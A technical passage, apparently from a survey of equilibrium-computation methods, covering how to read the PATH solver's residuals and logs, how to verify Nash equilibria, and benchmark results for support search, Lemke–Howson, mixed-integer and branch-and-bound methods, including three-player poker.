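If ρ is below 1/m, at least one row has slack at most ρ, since otherwise the probabilities could not add up to 1. The regret is therefore at most 2ρ + (m − 1)ρ = (m + 1)ρ.

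The regret can be nearly m times the residual ρ. If one row always has payoff 1, the other 1,000 rows always have payoff 0, and each of those 1,000 rows is played with probability 10⁻⁶, then ρ = 10⁻⁶ but the regret is 0.001. A solver that tests the Euclidean norm of the error vector does better, because the thousand errors give a residual of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the regret is then about 32 times the residual.

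The bound is far too loose for PATH's usual output. After each linear solve, PATH sets the variables outside the basis exactly to their bounds, so unused strategies normally have probability exactly 0. If every row in use has slack at most ρ, the regret is at most 2ρ.

If the payoffs are not scaled, the term (m − 1)ρ is multiplied by their range. Putting probability 10⁻⁶ on an option that loses a million dollars costs a dollar in expectation, but the residual is 10⁻⁶.

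A small regret gives a weaker bound on the residual. If u is the best-response payoff and the regret is ε, the product xᵢsᵢ of each strategy's probability and slack is at most ε, so the smaller factor is at most √ε. A strategy with probability 0.001 and slack 0.001 adds only 10⁻⁶ to the regret but 0.001 to the residual. PATH then keeps iterating on a profile that is already good enough for most purposes.

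### Solved problems that are not equilibria

In a normal-form game, the solutions of the stacked conditions are exactly the equilibria. In games where players make other kinds of decisions, a solver can satisfy every condition to 16 digits and still return a point that is not an equilibrium.

This happens because the KKT conditions only test small moves. Suppose a player chooses a number x between 0 and 2 and earns (x − 1)². The best choices are 0 and 2, but the worst choice, x = 1, also satisfies the conditions because the payoff is flat there. Ferris and Munson get the same three points from a sign error. A modeller who wants to *minimise* (x − 1)² but passes the function to the solver with the wrong sign gets 0, 1 and 2 as solutions, when only 1 is correct.

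When a modeller puts yes-or-no decisions into the complementarity format, every feasible combination of choices satisfies the optimality conditions, whether or not it is an equilibrium. *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* studies firms that each choose which markets to enter, subject to resource limits. The modeller replaces "y is 0 or 1" with the equation y(1 − y) = 0, which has a free multiplier γ. This adds the term γ(1 − 2y) to the optimality condition for y. The term equals γ at y = 0 and −γ at y = 1, so a suitable γ cancels any gain or loss from changing y.

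In the restaurant game, for example, if Alice and Bob may only choose pure strategies in this form, all four cells of the table satisfy the conditions, including the two in which they eat apart. Suppose Alice goes Italian while Bob goes Thai. Her payoff falls by 1 for each unit of y she puts on Italian, so γ = −1 satisfies the equation, although she would gain 1 by switching to Thai.

The 2025 paper instead uses a solver that can handle yes-or-no variables to minimise "disequilibrium", which in its basic form is the sum of all the players' regrets. It adapts this measure to shared constraints and solves 600 random market-entry games with 5 to 50 players. Every game had an equilibrium, to within a tolerance of 0.01, which surprised the researchers because they knew of no theorem that predicts it.

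### Reading PATH's log

PATH ends a successful run with the line "EXIT - solution found". Ferris and Munson warn that after any other exit line, the final point may not be a solution. GAMS reports the outcome as two codes. The solver status is 1 for a normal finish, 2 for the iteration limit, 3 for the time limit, 4 for another limit and 8 for an interruption by the user. The model status is 1, labelled "Optimal", if PATH found a solution, and 6, labelled "Intermediate Infeasible", if it did not.

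The solver labels "optimal" and "infeasible" come from optimisation and mislead in games. A solver can report "optimal" at an equilibrium that is not the best one, and "infeasible" when the game has an equilibrium.

The log has one line per major iteration. It gives the number of pivots, the residual, the step length, the size of the proximal perturbation and the name of the condition with the largest error. In a game with named strategies, this last entry often identifies the strategy or player behind the trouble. Each line also has a two-letter code, the first for the linear solver and the second for the step. SO is ideal, and SD and SB are fine. The others point to particular problems:

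| Code | Meaning | What to check first in a game |
|---|---|---|
| R, first letter | The linear solver met a ray | Starting strategies; larger u and v |
| N, first letter | The basis became singular | Duplicated strategies; a start with unequal supports |
| C, first letter | The pivots cycled | Ties in the payoffs |
| I, first letter | The solver reached its pivot limit | The pivot limit, or a start with more accurate supports |
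| T, first letter | Rounding errors exceeded the tolerance | Scaling of the payoffs |
| G, second letter | Gradient step | Repeated failures of the linear solver on earlier lines |
| W, second letter | Return to an earlier, better point | Strong curvature with three or more players |
| R, second letter | Restart | A stationary point that is not a solution |

If a restart succeeds, the log shows which options PATH changed, and the user can set them from the start in the next run. The option output_factorization_singularities makes PATH list the equations it identifies as linearly dependent.

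PATH prints the values of several merit functions at the final point. If the Fischer–Burmeister error is well above zero but the gradient is near zero, the solver is stuck at a stationary point. The gradient can be nonzero at a stationary point on a bound, as in the one-variable problem, where it is 0.06 at x = 0.

Disagreement between the merit functions is another warning. Ferris and Munson use the problem 0 ≤ x ⊥ 1/x ≥ 0, which has no solution because 1/x is positive wherever it is defined. PATH stopped near x = 9 × 10⁻¹⁷, where the Fischer–Burmeister error was equally small but the normal map error was about 10¹⁶. Payoff tables contain no such divisions, but market models with prices in a denominator do.

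On a classic land-use model, PATH reported a solution, but the gradient was seven orders of magnitude larger than the other errors. This happened because the model divides by rents, which fell to zero on remote land. Once landowners in the model could buy back land whose rent fell too low, PATH solved it and the gradient was small.

### A routine for checking an answer

The most useful check does not involve the solver at all:

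1. Set tiny negative probabilities to zero and rescale each player's probabilities to add up to 1. Compute the payoff of every pure strategy from the original tables, not from the function passed to PATH, and take each player's largest payoff minus their average payoff. This gives the regret and also catches sign errors, fixed variables and missing strategies. For six players with six actions each it needs about 280,000 table entries, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.
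2. With two players, keep only the supports and solve the linear conditions for them in exact fractions. If the solution passes, it is an exact equilibrium, and the solver's tolerance no longer matters.
3. Restart from varied supports, probabilities and payoff guesses. Record each distinct equilibrium with its index and its regret.
4. Add random numbers of up to σ = 0.0001 to the payoffs and solve again from the equilibrium found. The old profile has regret of at most 2σ in the new game. If the new equilibrium is nevertheless far away, the old one rested on a tie.
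5. Change the method. Gambit's Lemke–Howson program suits two players, and its path-following programs suit more.

The fifth step can also fail. In Billups and Watson's tests on general complementarity problems, some curves went to infinity, which cannot happen to the strategies in a finite game. The program failed to follow other curves where the Jacobian was poorly conditioned.

When PATH fails, it returns the best point it found, as measured by its merit function. The first check applies to that point too, and its regret is sometimes small enough for the point to be usable.

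Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so a failed run does not mean that none exists. If PATH's preprocessor reports that the problem has no solution, the model therefore does not match the game. The guarantee does not cover models that restrict players to pure strategies or impose shared constraints on them. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so restarting the solver cannot find one.

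## How the methods perform on test games

Measuring how often a solver fails in practice takes experiments on many games, because small games built to make it fail cannot show this. The results depend on which games the experimenters chose, what they counted as solved, and how long they let each run continue. Much of the older evidence comes from games with random payoffs, which are unusually easy to solve.

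### PATH in 1998

In 1998 Ferris and colleagues compared two versions of PATH on MCPLIB, a library of complementarity problems that comes with starting points. The older version used the merit function with kinks, and the newer one used the Fischer–Burmeister function and gradient steps. Each version made 732 runs, and a run counted as a success if it ended at a solution. One family of problems in the library, called "games", accounted for 25 of the runs:

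| Version | All 732 runs, no restarts | All 732 runs, with restarts | "Games", no restarts | "Games", with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 653 solved | 712 solved | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Newer | 695 solved | 722 solved | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Both versions failed on all three runs of "billups", the one-variable trap. On one of these runs the newer version used 290 major iterations, three restarts and 24 gradient steps before it stopped.

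The experiment tested only PATH, and every run started from a point supplied with the problem. Twenty-five runs are also too few to show how PATH performs on games with hundreds of strategies.

### Support search against Lemke–Howson

Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, tested a version of support enumeration that, for two players, tries supports of equal size before unequal ones and small supports before large ones. After choosing a set of rows, it deletes every column that some other column beats against all of those rows. It then solves a linear program for each remaining pair of supports.

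The test games came from GAMUT, a program that generates games from families in the research literature, such as price competition, wars of attrition and the traveller's dilemma. Porter and colleagues drew 100 two-player games, with 300 strategies per player, from each of 24 families, and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. The computers had 2.4 GHz Pentium processors, so the times matter less today than how the methods compare.

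The search had a lower median time than Lemke–Howson on every plotted family. It solved at least as many games on all but one, a family of location games, where it solved six fewer. Among games with uniformly random payoffs, Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600 strategies per player, while the search solved all those with up to 1,000.

Three details of the experiment favoured the search:

- The Lemke–Howson program, from Gambit, used slower mathematical software. Porter and colleagues judged this too small an effect to explain the gap.
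- Gambit always dropped the label of the first row. Following the paths for all the starting labels in parallel was faster on most families, but still slower than the search.
- In many families, more than half the games had a pure equilibrium, which the search finds in its first step. The median time for such a family measures little else.

A game with six players and five strategies each has 15,625 cells and 93,750 payoffs. The many-player search again had the lowest median time on all 22 families, ahead of the global Newton method and simplicial subdivision (path-following on finer and finer grids). On random six-player games with seven or eight strategies per player, the search still solved most games, while the other two methods solved none.

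### Why random games are easy

Suppose every payoff in an n×n game is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A cell is a pure equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the highest in its column and the column player's is the highest in its row. Each condition holds independently with probability 1/n, so a cell is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n². There are n² cells, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. As n grows, the probability that a game has at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent.

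Equilibria in which each player mixes two strategies are even more common. For any two columns, each row corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the row player's payoffs in those columns. Two rows can both be best responses to a mixture of the columns only if their points are neighbours on the upper-right boundary of the convex hull. If there are h such neighbouring pairs on average, a given pair of rows is one of them with probability h divided by the number of row pairs.

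The same reasoning applies to the columns. Because the two players' payoffs are independent, multiplying the two probabilities by the number of ways to choose two rows and two columns gives an average of h² equilibria of this type. For payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, h grows like (2/3) ln n. With 300 strategies, h is about 3.7, so a game has about 14 such equilibria on average.

According to Černý and colleagues, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta proved in 2007 that, with probability 1 − O(1/log n), a random two-player game with uniform or Gaussian payoffs has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two strategies. The share of games without such an equilibrium therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, which an average alone would not show.

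With pruning, finding these equilibria takes little computation. A 300×300 game has about two billion ways to choose two rows and two columns. But once the search has fixed two rows, it keeps a column only if no other column gives the column player a higher payoff in both. On average, this leaves about 6 of the 300 columns and about 19 of the 44,850 pairs of columns to examine.

Many of the structured families in GAMUT are easy too. Černý and colleagues generated games from five families, with up to six players and six strategies each, and checked every pure profile. This took at most two seconds per game, since the largest games have only 46,656 profiles. Only random graphical games consistently had equilibria that were not trivial to find.

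### Where the easy games end

Porter and colleagues found the hardest games by varying the correlation ρ between the two players' payoffs in the same cell. At ρ = 1 the players have the same payoffs, and at ρ = −1 the game is zero-sum. As ρ fell from 0 to −0.3, the support search went from fast to mostly unsuccessful. Lemke–Howson changed similarly, but at values of ρ about 0.3 higher. At ρ = −0.9, neither method solved any 300×300 games within the time limit.

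With 300 strategies per player, a pure equilibrium typically needs a cell where both payoffs are nearly three standard deviations above average. At ρ = −0.9 the sum of the two payoffs varies so little that its value in such a cell would be more than ten standard deviations above its average. The remaining equilibria are mixed and tend to use about half of each player's strategies, and each player has about 9 × 10⁸⁸ supports of that size.

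Savani and von Stengel's games are hard for a related reason: their equilibria also have large supports, which are difficult to find among the many other possible supports. The two-player games in the PPAD-completeness proof are almost zero-sum, so they are also near ρ = −1.

By this measure, applications with strong conflicts of interest are closer to the hard games. Patrols try to intercept smugglers who are trying to avoid them, so both must randomise over many routes. Poker players likewise need to mix bluffs with bets on strong hands. Games about shared standards or meeting places are closer to the easy games because the players' interests partly agree, and they often have pure equilibria. Models of price competition often have pure equilibria too, depending on the details of the market.

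The hard games are close to zero-sum games, which linear programming solves quickly. This helps when a game is nearly zero-sum. If the players' payoffs in every cell add up to within δ of the same constant, an equilibrium of the zero-sum game with payoffs (A − B)/2 for the row player gives each player a regret of at most δ in the original game.

### Yes-or-no variables

In 2005 Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer wrote the two-player problem as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each strategy has a yes-or-no variable b, a probability p and a slack r. The conditions are

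p ≤ 1 − b and r ≤ Ub,

where U is the gap between the player's largest and smallest payoffs. If b = 1, the strategy has probability zero. If b = 0, its slack must be zero. The solver branches on the values of b, which amounts to searching over supports, but one linear program can rule out many supports at once. The solver can also maximise an objective such as the players' total payoff, so it can find the best equilibrium instead of an arbitrary one.

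Sandholm and colleagues found that their program was faster than Lemke–Howson on GAMUT games but slower than the support search. They then generated games whose equilibria all have medium-sized supports. The program was far faster than the support search on these games, but it did not beat Lemke–Howson. The ranking of the three methods therefore depends on the size of the supports.

Ganzfried (2020), in *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, extended this program to more players by adding a variable for each product of probabilities. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, had just gained the ability to solve such problems to global optimality. Ganzfried generated 1,000 random games of each size (100 of the largest) and stopped each run after 900 seconds. The comparison is with the exclusion method, which splits the space of strategies into regions and discards those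 that cannot contain an equilibrium. Its figures come from an earlier study on a similar laptop:

| Players | Strategies each | Ganzfried's average time | Ganzfried's runs over the limit | Exclusion method's runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.02 s | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.86 s | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.35 s | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.12 s | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 608 s | 58% | 46% |

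The largest of these games has only 243 cells, but the program needs 780 variables for its probabilities and their products, compared with 90 for a game with three players and five strategies each.

Ganzfried also solved all the valid games from nine GAMUT families with three players and three strategies, with an average time of at most 0.03 seconds in each family. The earlier study had run Gambit's methods on the same families. A game counted as unsolved if the program got stuck, returned nothing or returned a profile with regret above 0.001. Logit tracing failed on at most 1 per cent of games in any family. The global Newton method failed on 0.1 to 30 per cent, depending on the family, and iterated polymatrix approximation failed on more than half the games in eight of the nine families. These results are for old versions of Gambit, but they show that methods with similar theory can perform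 very differently in practice.

### Branch-and-bound on the complementarity conditions

Černý and colleagues removed the yes-or-no variables and minimised ϖ, the largest product of a probability and its slack. Their method, spatial branch-and-bound, divides the ranges of the probabilities and values into boxes. In each box it replaces every product of variables with linear bounds and solves a linear program, which gives a lower limit on ϖ. If this limit is above the best ϖ found so far, the box cannot contain an equilibrium, so the solver discards it. Otherwise the solver splits the box and repeats.

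Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the bounds on the product xy are max(0, x + y − 1) and min(x, y). At the centre of this box, where x = y = 1/2, they allow any value from 0 to 1/2, although the true product is 1/4. If both variables lie between 0 and 1/2, the bounds at the centre allow values from 0 to 1/8, a range one quarter as wide.

The method first runs a local solver to find a profile with a small ϖ, which lets it discard more boxes. If the solver reaches ϖ = 0, the search ends. Otherwise, the method searches the remaining boxes.

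The tests used 96 random graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on neighbours in a network. The games had five or six players with three to six strategies each, and each run had a limit of one hour:

| Method | Games solved | Type of method |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program in Gurobi | 19 of 96 | Complete |
| CMR, a 2023 program by Zhang, An and Subrahmanian | 20 of 96 | Complete |
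| Spatial branch-and-bound | 96 of 96 | Complete |
| ADIDAS | 96 of 96 | Local |

ADIDAS follows approximate gradients, so it is not a complete method, meaning one that finds an equilibrium of every game if it runs for long enough. Its regrets were usually larger than those of branch-and-bound. When branch-and-bound was stopped once it roughly matched ADIDAS's regret, it was faster than ADIDAS on the smaller games and about as fast on six-player games with five or six strategies.

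The experiment covers only one family of games, though Černý and colleagues chose it because the others were too easy. Their charts give a total time for each game, so they do not show how often the local solver had already found an equilibrium. CMR was better on a few games played on road-like networks.

Neither Ganzfried nor Černý and colleagues ran PATH on their games. Ganzfried expected solvers designed for nonlinear complementarity problems to outperform Gurobi's general method, but was somewhat unsure because several of Gambit's standard methods had done badly.

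### Three-player poker

The payoff table for a game with hidden cards can be enormous. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player antes one chip, receives one card from a deck of four and can make or call a single one-chip bet. Each player can face 16 situations with two choices in each, which gives each player 65,536 pure strategies. The full payoff table would have about 280 trillion cells.

Ganzfried (2025) avoided the table by using the sequence form, which has one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves. The KKT conditions of the three players then form a nonlinear complementarity problem, and Gurobi solves it as a quadratic program. Before solving, Ganzfried deleted clearly bad moves, such as calling a bet with the lowest card:

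| Version of the game | Quadratic program | Gambit's logit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bad moves | 2.47 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Full game | No solution in 24 hours | 2 minutes 34 seconds |

On the smaller version, the largest regret was about 10⁻¹⁷ chips for the quadratic program and 0.000017 chips for logit tracing. The two methods found different equilibria. The third player wins an average of about 0.042 chips per hand in the quadratic program's equilibrium and 0.048 in logit tracing's.

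Ganzfried did not verify the regret of logit tracing's answer to the full game, and the comparison uses only one game. In that game, deleting the dominated moves made the difference between an answer in a few seconds and no answer. Removing dominated moves first is therefore worthwhile with any solver.

On ordinary payoff tables with three players and six strategies, the same approach took 7.0 seconds, compared with 18.9 for Ganzfried's 2020 program. Newer methods, including branch-and-bound, are even faster.

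### Games with continuous choices

Many equilibrium models have no payoff table because the players choose quantities, prices or steering angles. Bemporad (2026), in *NashOpt*, presents a free Python library for such games, including games with constraints that the players share. It stacks the players' KKT conditions, as PATH models do, and offers three ways to solve them:

- If costs are quadratic and constraints linear, it can use a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each constraint.
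- For general nonlinear games, it minimises the sum of squared errors, using the Fischer–Burmeister function.
- For some quadratic games, it can also update one player at a time and repeat until the choices settle.

In a game with three players and six variables, the mixed-integer program took 5 to 10 milliseconds per equilibrium and found three different equilibria. It took 8 milliseconds to find the equilibrium in which all players have the same Lagrange multipliers for the shared constraints, compared with 14 for the one-player-at-a-time method and 230 for least squares. On larger random games, the mixed-integer program was about a hundred times as fast as least squares. Its advantage shrank as the number of shared constraints grew to 300, because each constraint adds a binary variable.

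These timings compare NashOpt's methods only with each other. When the players' problems are not convex, a solution from NashOpt needs the same best-response check as one from PATH.

### Choosing a method

For two players with a few hundred strategies each, it makes sense to delete strictly dominated strategies, check every cell for a pure equilibrium, and then try supports of two strategies each. A 300×300 game has only 90,000 cells, so checking them takes a fraction of a second. If these steps fail, the next choices are Lemke–Howson from several starting labels and PATH from varied starting points. If the players' payoffs sum to nearly zero in every cell, the zero-sum approximation quickly gives an approximate equilibrium with a known regret. A mixed-integer program works well when the user wants the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and the game is small enough to solve to optimality.

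With three or more players, checking all pure profiles is still the best first step. Branch-and-bound is a good second step for games with up to about six players and six strategies each, the largest size Černý and colleagues tested. If it runs out of time, it returns its best profile with a bound on regret, whereas an unfinished support search returns nothing. For games of moderate size that branch-and-bound cannot solve, Ganzfried recommends logit tracing.

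Beyond that, the size of the payoff table becomes the obstacle. Ten players with ten strategies each need 100 billion payoffs, or about 800 gigabytes. Complete methods that read the whole table are then impractical, so local methods are used instead. One of them, ADIDAS, samples the payoffs and can handle games with billions of outcomes. Simple self-play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the others' past choices, also scales well but is often inaccurate. In tests that Ganzfried reports, its average regret was 0.056 after 10,000 rounds on random games with three players and ten strategies.

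PATH has the strongest record on structured equilibrium models, such as markets with many firms and prices. In the 1998 tests, the newer version with restarts succeeded in all 425 runs on models generated with MPSGE, a tool for building models of whole economies. Such models usually have a sensible starting point, such as last year's prices and quantities, and most of their equations involve only a few variables.
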